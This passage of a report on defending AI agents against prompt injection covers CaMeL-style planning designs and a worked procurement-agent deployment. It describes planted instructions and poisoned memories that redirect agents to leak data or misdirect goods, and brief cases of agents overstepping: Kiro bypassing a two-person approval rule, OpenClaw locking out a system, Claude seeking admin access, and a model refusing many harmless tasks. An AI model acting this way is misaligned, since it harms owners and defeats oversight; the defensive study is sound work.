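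Those agents ran without policies, so the figures show only how much planning in advance reduces task completion. Policies can reduce it by as much again. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completed. A buyer who sees a high completion rate should ask whether the policies were on, because without them CaMeL would have sent Bob's document to the attacker.

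### Simpler designs

CaMeL is one of the more elaborate ways to follow the rule that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose. They describe six patterns, and a small team could build several of them.

| Pattern | How it limits the agent | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. | Make the model pick the wrong listed action, if the injection is in the user's own request |
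| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. | Change what those calls contain, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no. | Get its own document misjudged |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text without tools. | Return a false value, such as a wrong address |
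| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program, as in CaMeL. | Change the values that the program uses, unless a policy stops it |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer. | Influence the steps before the removal |

The right pattern depends on the job. For the recruiter who uses a model to score applications, map-reduce would stop hidden text in one CV from lowering other candidates' scores, though the dishonest candidate could still raise their own. An action selector would suit a customer service chatbot that only needs to direct people to the right page, but it couldn't summarise an inbox, because the model never receives the results of its actions.

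Another design, FIDES, selectively hides untrusted data from the planning model. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) reports that FIDES completed a wide range of AgentDojo tasks with a modest loss of usefulness. Garby and colleagues explain that FIDES can let very short answers, such as yes or no, past a policy because they give an attacker little influence. They object that a reviewer can't tell from a single run whether such an answer was harmless or part of a leak.

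### Gaps that later work has found

CaMeL protects one agent, and its protection can fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to send a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. The coordinator got the details from a database agent, whose database contained an instruction the researchers had planted. CaMeL kept this text away from the planning models of both agents. But the coordinator then pasted the summary, including the planted text, into its request to a notification agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instructions. The notification agent's planner followed the planted text and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

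The researchers' remedy is to split each request between agents into two parts. One is an instruction, which the interpreter rejects if any of it came from a tool. The other is a set of named values that the receiving planner can use but not read. They attacked each of the five models 949 times in a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% succeeded with CaMeL on each agent separately. None succeeded with the split requests, but splitting them reduced task completion in the professional tasks by a further 3.2 points on average.

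Provenance tracking can also miss information that leaks through a program's choices. In an example from Garby and colleagues, an email must reveal nothing about a customer's bank balance. The program first marks the customer as rich, then removes the mark if the balance is low. If the balance is high, the mark is left unchanged, so CaMeL never tags it as secret. A later step can then send an email whenever the mark is present, and the recipient learns that the balance is high.

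An attacker can't make the planner write that program, because the planner receives only the owner's request. But the planner might write a similar one to carry out an ordinary request. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a plan whose next step depends on the quarantined model's answer. An injection can make that answer depend on private notes, so an outsider who sees which step the agent took learns something about the notes.

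Garby and colleagues built a system that tracks these choices as well. They used the proof-checking language Lean to prove, roughly, that changing a secret does not change the chances of anything an outsider can see, apart from whether the program finishes. An agent built this way completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without its policies, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The proof covers the tracking, but someone still has to label the right data as secret or untrusted.

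CaMeL also checks one tool call at a time, so it can't easily enforce a rule about a whole job. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team that wants every incident ticket resolved or escalated before the agent finishes. The paper's system checks the planner's complete program before any tool runs, searching for a path that would break a rule. If it finds one, it describes the path to the planner, which can then repair the program, for instance by adding a missing approval. The system simplifies loops to keep the search manageable, so it may reject some safe programs.

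*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) lets the planner see a little of the data, to recover some of the lost usefulness. When the agent reads an invoice, a trusted gateway keeps the original and returns a reference number with a short summary, such as the supplier, amount and due date. To send the invoice, the agent has to propose the exact message and recipient. A separate program, the only one that can reach the email service, checks that a policy has approved that exact request before it attaches the invoice. If a hijacked agent changes the recipient after approval, the program does not send the email.

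With GPT-4o-mini, SecureClaw reduced the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.6%, but it completed 60.8% of harmless AgentDojo tasks, compared with 70.1% for an undefended agent. The next most secure defence in Ma and Schmid's comparison, DRIFT, let 2.4% of attacks succeed and completed 59.8% of harmless tasks. SecureClaw's summaries can include up to 512 characters of a text field, which may give an attacker room for a short instruction. The design allows this risk because the planner can't send anything without approval.

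### What a secure plan can still get wrong

An injection can still corrupt the information that a fixed plan handles. If the owner asks the assistant to send today's schedule to the boss, an injection in a calendar entry can't change the recipient, but it can change the contents of the schedule. Provenance tracking helps when a more reliable source exists. For example, a policy could block payments to a bank account whose number came from an email, and require the number to come from the company's own supplier register. Other facts, such as whether a project is on time, may have no such source, in which case the assistant has to trust the email or ask someone.

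Someone must also write the policies and keep them up to date. CaMeL's developers acknowledge this burden and the risk that users who see too many approval requests will start accepting them all. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, doubts that ordinary users can manage security policies and hopes for well-chosen defaults. "Send only to known addresses" is a reasonable default for email, but a hospital would need rules about which clinic may receive which patient's record, and would have to update them as the list of clinics changes.

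Planning in advance suits some jobs much better than others. The assistant that books meetings with anyone who asks can plan in advance, even though it acts on strangers' requests. Its program can go through the emails, have the quarantined model extract any proposed times, and create an event for each. The emails affect how many meetings it books, but not what kind of action it takes. A request to fix whatever problem a bug report describes is harder, because the planner can't choose the steps before reading the report.

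Open-ended browsing is even harder. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to an agent that operates a computer through its screen. The planner has to prepare for everything the screen might show, so its plans are long. It produced about three times as much output as the quarantined model that read the screen. Running 17 tasks with CaMeL cost $5.40, or $11.57 with an extra check on the structure of what the agent was viewing. Long plans may also be less secure. Untrusted text can't add a step, but it can influence which of the prepared steps the agent takes, and a plan with more branches gives an attacker more options.

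Finally, a policy can permit an action that turns out to be wrong. Ma and Schmid state that their design doesn't guarantee that an allowed action is what the user wanted. Deng and colleagues show how this can happen without an attacker. They asked OpenClaw for a basic security check, and it changed the firewall and stopped services until nobody could reach the system, although each step was defensible by itself. Chu likewise warns that a combination of authorised actions can cause harm. A check on the whole plan, as in CaMeLoT, could catch such a sequence, but only if someone had already written a rule against it.

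### What each view gains

For people who think the main problem is that agents have too much access, these designs offer more precise permissions. An ordinary permission either allows the assistant to send email or blocks it. A policy based on provenance can take into account where an address came from, so the assistant can send a contract to an address the owner typed but not to one it found in a message. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly advises companies that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions an agent may take.

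This evidence most strongly supports the view that the weakness lies in the model. CaMeL prevents much of the harm without fixing that weakness, which supports David C's advice to restrict the system around the model. The weakness also returns wherever a planner reads untrusted text, as the notification agent shows.

The designs offer less protection against harm that an agent causes by itself. The privileged model can misinterpret its owner's request and write a harmful program, and the interpreter will run it if the policies allow it. The designs still help somewhat, because software or a person can inspect a complete program before it runs, and an agent that follows one is less able to improvise when it meets an obstacle. An agent like Kiro, which bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes, would have had to include the bypass in its plan or stop and plan again.

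### From test tasks to real work

Results on AgentDojo are weak evidence that CaMeL is more secure than its rivals. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also reduced successful attacks on GPT-4o to zero with a simple filter, a language model that removes suspicious text from tool results, and their agent completed 74.1% of harmless tasks. They concluded that the benchmark's attacks were too weak, and found bugs and flawed measures of success in it. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without a defence, so the test couldn't show whether CaMeL would have helped it.

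CaMeL's structure is the better reason to trust it. A more sophisticated injection may get past a filter, since the filter has to read it, but it won't reach CaMeL's planner. This protection should hold in real use if every action goes through the interpreter and the tags are correct. A tool that copies data to another company without going through the interpreter would break the first condition.

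The completion rates are less likely to carry over. A planner that never sees a tool's output has to know the output's format in advance, so Peters-Gill and colleagues added a description of the format to every tool, as CaMeL's developers had done. A company with hundreds of poorly documented tools would have to do this work before its agent could function. Test scores can also be misleadingly low. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, perhaps because it associated the setting with attacks.

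Commercial products already use parts of these designs. In Claude Code, the model that approves actions does not see tool results, much like CaMeL's planner, but the agent that proposes the actions still reads them. Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak blocked one route by which data could leave, but did not change Copilot's access to private files and to email from strangers.

Research has concentrated on how hostile text reaches agents. Hossain and colleagues classified 66% of the papers in their review as being about attacks through an agent's inputs, and only 4.7% as being about its actions, such as misuse of tools or escape from a sandbox. Organisations that adopt these designs will therefore have to find out for themselves how many of their tasks fit a fixed plan. Before giving an agent any real access, they can have the planner write programs for a sample of past requests and check how many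 of the programs would have completed the request.

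## What a responsible deployment requires, worked through one case

The procurement agent in the agencies' scenario had broad access to finance, email and contracts, which let an attacker change contracts and approve payments. Suppose a manufacturing company that places 300 orders a month wants similar help at less risk. It should first decide which parts of the work need an agent.

Most of the company's purchasing tasks don't need an agent. An ordinary program can compare an invoice with an order and a delivery record, and a short script can reorder screws when stock runs low. If managers must approve every £15 stationery purchase and never refuse one, the company could drop the approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest considering such changes before turning to an agent. The remaining work involves language that varies too much for a script, such as finding the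 agreed price in a long contract or turning a manager's email into an order. A language model is useful for this work and doesn't need permission to make payments.

The redesigned agent therefore reads documents and drafts orders. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) favours narrow agents like this one because precise safety requirements are hard to state for an agent that might do anything.

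### From losses to constraints

System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec) is the security version of STPA, which the agencies recommend and safety engineers already use for aircraft. *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) describes it as a top-down analysis by a team of security, operations and subject specialists. The company's team should include someone who pays invoices and someone from the warehouse.

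The team first names the losses the company can't accept. Doshi and colleagues do this by listing everyone the agent affects, asking what each values, and treating the opposite as a loss. The company values its money, so paying someone it doesn't owe is a loss. Suppliers value prompt payment and the secrecy of their prices, so late payments and leaked contracts are losses too. A team that thought only about attackers might have left out late payments.

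Next, the team draws a diagram showing who controls what and what information each person or system relies on. The finance director sets spending limits, the agent drafts orders, the purchasing manager approves them, warehouse staff record deliveries, and the payment system instructs the bank to pay. The payment system takes account numbers from a register of suppliers, so anyone who can edit the register can redirect a payment without having permission to make one.

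The team then looks for unsafe actions, including failing to take an action or continuing one for too long. From each, the team derives a constraint, a rule the system must enforce.

| Unsafe action | Constraint |
|---|---|
| The payment system pays an altered invoice. | It pays only if the supplier, account number, items and price match the company's own register, order and delivery record. |
| It pays before the goods arrive. | It needs a delivery record made by warehouse staff. |
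| Nobody pays a genuine invoice that fails the match. | A finance clerk reviews every mismatch within two working days. |
| Monthly payments continue after a contract ends. | Each recurring payment expires with its contract. |
| The agent reveals one supplier's prices to another. | The agent can open only one supplier's files while drafting an order. |

The team waits until the last step to ask how each unsafe action might come about. An invoice could have the wrong account number because a criminal took over the supplier's mailbox, a compromised tool rewrote the document, the agent relied on a poisoned memory, or a clerk made a typing error. The same constraint blocks the payment in all four cases, so the team can write it without first classifying every possible attack. It also blocks attacks nobody has thought of, provided they depend on paying an invoice that doesn't match. Young and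 Leveson similarly shift attention from the threat to the system that allowed it to cause a loss.

The scenarios are still useful because they show how a constraint could fail. If an attacker persuades staff to change the register, an altered invoice will match it, so changes to the register need their own constraint. The team may also miss a secret price leaving the company inside an ordinary order, because a drawing of who controls what makes payments easier to follow than information. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) adds the movement of data to the analysis to overcome limitations of the original method, using a digital car key as its example.

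### Turning constraints into permissions

If the company only puts a constraint in the agent's instructions, the agent may not follow it. Doshi and colleagues give the example of an agent that resolves calendar clashes. It moves a work meeting to make room for its user's medical appointment, then tells colleagues what the appointment is for, even though nobody has attacked it. A rule against revealing private information would depend on the model's judgement, so the researchers propose rules that software can check. Event details are private to people who aren't attending, anything derived from those details is at least as private, and an email can't contain data its recipient isn't allowed to see.

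Their design has four kinds of rule, which block an action, require it, allow it without the user's confirmation, or allow it only once the user confirms. They tested the rules in a mathematical model of the agent. An automated checker quickly found a way for private data to leak when there were no rules, but found none in the sequences it explored when the rules were in place. They had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a working agent. The protection also depends on private data being labeled correctly.

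The company could apply its constraints to the agent's main tasks as follows:

| Action | Agent's access | Automatic check | Human approval | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a contract | Read-only access to one supplier's files, which ends with the task | The file belongs to the supplier named in the manager's request. | None | Nobody can undo a leak, so the agent can't send messages. |
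| Draft an order | It can fill in a form with fixed fields, but can't send it. | The supplier, items and price match the contract, and the order is within budget. | The purchasing manager approves each order. | Delete the draft, or cancel the order before the supplier ships it. |
| Change bank details | None; it can only tell staff about a request. | The system delays the change for two days and alerts the supplier's existing contact. | Two employees approve it, after one has called a number already on file. | Restore the old details; money already sent may be lost. |
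| Approve a payment | None | The payment system matches the records and limits automatic payments to £5,000 per invoice and £20,000 per day. | A finance clerk approves larger payments and reviews mismatches. | Cancel it during an overnight hold; after that, ask for the money back. |

The overnight hold is there because, as Mallah points out, nobody can recall a settled payment or a sent message. Mallah recommends preparing such actions in a holding area before carrying them out, and having a person authorise any that are definitely irreversible.

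The agent can no longer pay a criminal directly, but it can still draft a bad order. If it writes 500 motors instead of 50 and the manager approves the order, the invoice and delivery record will match it, and the payment system will pay. Much therefore depends on how carefully the manager reads the draft.

### When to ask a person

Many people avoid approval requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have used a mode that bypasses approvals or told the agent not to ask again before running commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the action would do. For example, a request to run a file called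 setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains.

People who do answer the requests also make many mistakes. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a professional software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who reviewed every action approved about 40% of those seven, and an automated reviewer let through about 46%. A third group, who first wrote their own standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, let through about 60%. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", then approved most of the excessive actions they were asked about.

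These results suggest that the company shouldn't leave each buyer to write the agent's rules. They don't show that rules written by the company would work better, since Yan didn't test any.

A clearer approval request helps the user spot problems. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the user can't see the problem without knowing how the agent made the file.

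The researchers had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about requests like this, half of them unsafe. The table shows the results for four ways of presenting a request.

| What the person saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
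| The details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The advantage of the last version over the full log could be due to chance. Real reviewers may also do worse, because they have less reason to stay alert when only one request in several hundred is unsafe.

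A good screen would show the purchasing manager the original request for 50 motors next to the exact order for 500. It would also state the combined effect, such as using up the department's whole budget for the quarter, and link to the supporting records. Software outside the agent should produce this information, since a hijacked agent could describe its order misleadingly.

Even the best version let through about a quarter of the unsafe requests, so the company should ask a person for approval only after automatic checks. A request is worth a person's time if a mistake would be costly or hard to undo and the person has information the software lacks. The manager knows whether the factory needs 500 motors, but is no better than a program at comparing two account numbers. If the agent makes ten tool calls per order, approving every call would mean 3,000 requests a month, while approving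 only finished orders would mean 300, or about 14 per working day.

The agent must not decide when to ask for approval, because a hijacked agent would choose not to and a mistaken one may see no reason to. In one case Anthropic describes, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, but an automatic check stopped it. An agent that misjudges how much access a task needs could also misjudge whether the task needs approval.

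The purchasing system should therefore trigger the request, using fixed rules about price, supplier and type of goods. The agent can ask more questions but can't skip a required one. The price rule also has to apply to the total of related orders, or the agent could avoid a £500 limit by splitting an £800 order in two.

### Widening access in stages

The agencies recommend expanding an agent's access gradually, but they don't say how much evidence each step needs. The company might use a plan like this:

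| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft orders from past requests in a copy of the purchasing system | Staff find no serious error in 300 drafts, and testers can't get the agent to break a constraint. |
| 2 | Draft real orders, with the manager approving each one | Staff find no serious error in 600 drafts, and the manager catches at least nine of ten bad orders that colleagues have planted. |
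| 3 | Send orders of up to £500 for goods already under contract, with a total limit of £2,000 per day | After three months, the company reviews the results and decides whether to raise the limits. |

If the 600 drafts are a fair sample and none has a serious error, the company can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 0.5%. That could still mean one or two bad orders a month, and the company learns little from the drafts about an attacker who hasn't tried yet. The spending limit therefore matters more. If an attacker controlled the agent for five working days before anyone noticed, the company would order at most £10,000 of unwanted goods.

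The planted orders test the manager as well as the agent. A month without rejections may mean that the agent is doing well or that the manager has stopped reading the orders. If the manager can't catch nine out of ten planted orders, the company should improve the approval screen or reduce the number of requests before giving the agent more freedom.

The company also needs conditions for withdrawing access. The agent should return to stage 1 automatically if it tries to open another supplier's files or call an unapproved tool. The same should happen when the model version or a tool changes, and the agent should stay at stage 1 until the company has repeated its tests. Mallah recommends that permissions expire unless someone renews them, so those granted at stage 3 could expire every three months.

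The company can withdraw the agent only if people can still do the work. Mallah warns that an organisation may keep the authority to shut an agent down while losing the skills to manage without it. The purchasing team could practise by handling orders by hand one day each quarter, which would also show how long the company could cope without the agent.

### An incident

During stage 3, the warehouse reports that two small orders of power tools haven't arrived. The supplier says it delivered them to the address on the order forms, which is in another town. The company's automatic checks cover the supplier, items, price and budget, but not the delivery address. The cause could be an attack, a mistake or a stolen key.

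The company should respond in the same way at first, whatever the cause:

1. **Stop the agent.** The employee who takes the call pauses it without waiting for a manager's permission. The purchasing system holds any orders the supplier hasn't shipped.
2. **Revoke its credentials.** Pausing the agent doesn't stop someone who has copied its key, so the company cancels the key at every service that accepts it. Mallah recommends one simple interface for stopping an agent, revoking all its credentials and reviewing what it has done.
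3. **Preserve the context and memory.** Staff copy the agent's full context, stored memories, tool descriptions and logs before anyone restarts or cleans it. They keep these copies away from other agents, because a hidden instruction could also hijack an assistant that someone uses to summarise the evidence.
4. **Check other agents.** Staff search the memories and recent actions of every agent that shares a tool or data with this one, looking for the same address. They pause any that can place orders until they have done so.
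5. **Notify the people affected.** The supplier needs the order numbers and a request to stop deliveries to that address. If a tool may be responsible, its supplier needs to know too, since other customers could be at risk.
6. **Report the incident.** The first report gives the time, the known losses and the steps taken, and lists the cause as unknown. The company can correct it later.

The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA list evidence collection before shutdown, but tell organisations to consult all the listed practices throughout an incident. If an agent can spend money, stopping it first seems better, provided the harness can pause it without erasing anything. The agencies also recommend planning responses to particular scenarios, building software to carry them out, and practising with drills, which would show whether pausing the agent deletes its context.

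The company shouldn't delay any of these steps to establish the cause, because the supplier needs to stop the next delivery whatever the cause was. Investigators can then take as long as they need. The agencies recommend a related method, Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), for finding the causes of an incident in the system as a whole. Suppose the investigators find that the agent saved the address three weeks earlier from an email that claimed the warehouse had moved. Deleting that memory would remove one false address, but the agent could save another the next day. The company should therefore have the purchasing system accept delivery addresses only from its own list, test the change, and restart the agent at stage 2 with a clean memory.

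The team missed this constraint in its original analysis because it considered where money went but not where goods went. The spending limit still kept the loss small. The warehouse also never recorded delivery of the missing tools, so the payment system hasn't paid for them, though the supplier may still expect payment.

### Who is responsible for what

The company can't do all of this alone. The model's developer can train it to resist planted instructions, publish test results that include failures, and warn customers before changing or withdrawing a version. But the developer doesn't know where the company's warehouses are, so it can't check a delivery address.

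The tool supplier should describe accurately what its tool does, offer narrow permissions and fixed versions, keep records of the tool's actions, and tell customers promptly about a compromise. Doshi and colleagues want every tool that connects through MCP to carry labels stating what it can do, how confidential its data is and whether its output is trustworthy. A company should not rely on labels from a supplier it doesn't trust, because a malicious supplier could label its tool as safe. Mallah proposes a mandatory list of the models, tools and other components in each agent system, with their versions and known weaknesses. With such a list, the company could quickly find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects its system.

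The deploying company chooses the agent's tasks, access, limits and approval rules, and it must be able to stop the agent. It should also name one person responsible for the agent, since the purchasing, finance and IT departments could each assume that another is watching it. Mallah argues that legal liability should fall on developers, deployers and users, never on the agent.

More than one party may have contributed to the same loss. In the power tools case, the model acted on a false email, but only the company could have compared the address with its own list. If a tool had changed the address after the agent filled in the form, the tool's supplier would bear much more of the responsibility. Contracts should specify who must provide records and how quickly, because the company will need them before anyone has agreed who was at fault.

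### What the controls cost

The main objection is that an agent with this many restrictions may not be worth having. Anthropic reports that business customers who let an automatic check replace most approval requests produce about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic sells the product, and the customers who chose this mode may have been more productive anyway. But frequent interruptions take time, and Doshi and colleagues accept that their guarantees may make an agent less useful.

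The company could keep most of the benefit of having the agent draft orders. If an employee takes 15 minutes to prepare an order by hand, 300 orders take 75 hours a month. Reviewing the agent's drafts at 33 seconds each, the median time in the approval study, would take less than three hours. If a careful review takes five minutes, reviewing all 300 would take 25 hours, a third of the time needed to prepare them by hand. The company would also have to pay for the analysis, testing and monitoring, so a business that places ten orders a month would probably do better without the agent.

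The objection is weaker for payments and bank details. An ordinary program can match invoices, and phoning the supplier is a better way to check a new account number than having a model infer from an email whether it is genuine, so the company loses little by keeping the agent out of these tasks.

It is strongest for open-ended work that uses confidential information. An agent that can open only one supplier's files at a time can't compare quotations. A separate agent that can't place orders or send messages could read several quotations and compare them for the manager. But this wouldn't work for negotiating with several suppliers by email, where the agent would need to know their prices, read their replies and write back freely. Having a person approve every message would cancel much of the time saved, and leaving the agent unsupervised could expose every supplier's prices. If the company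 can't accept that exposure, its buyers should do the negotiating themselves.
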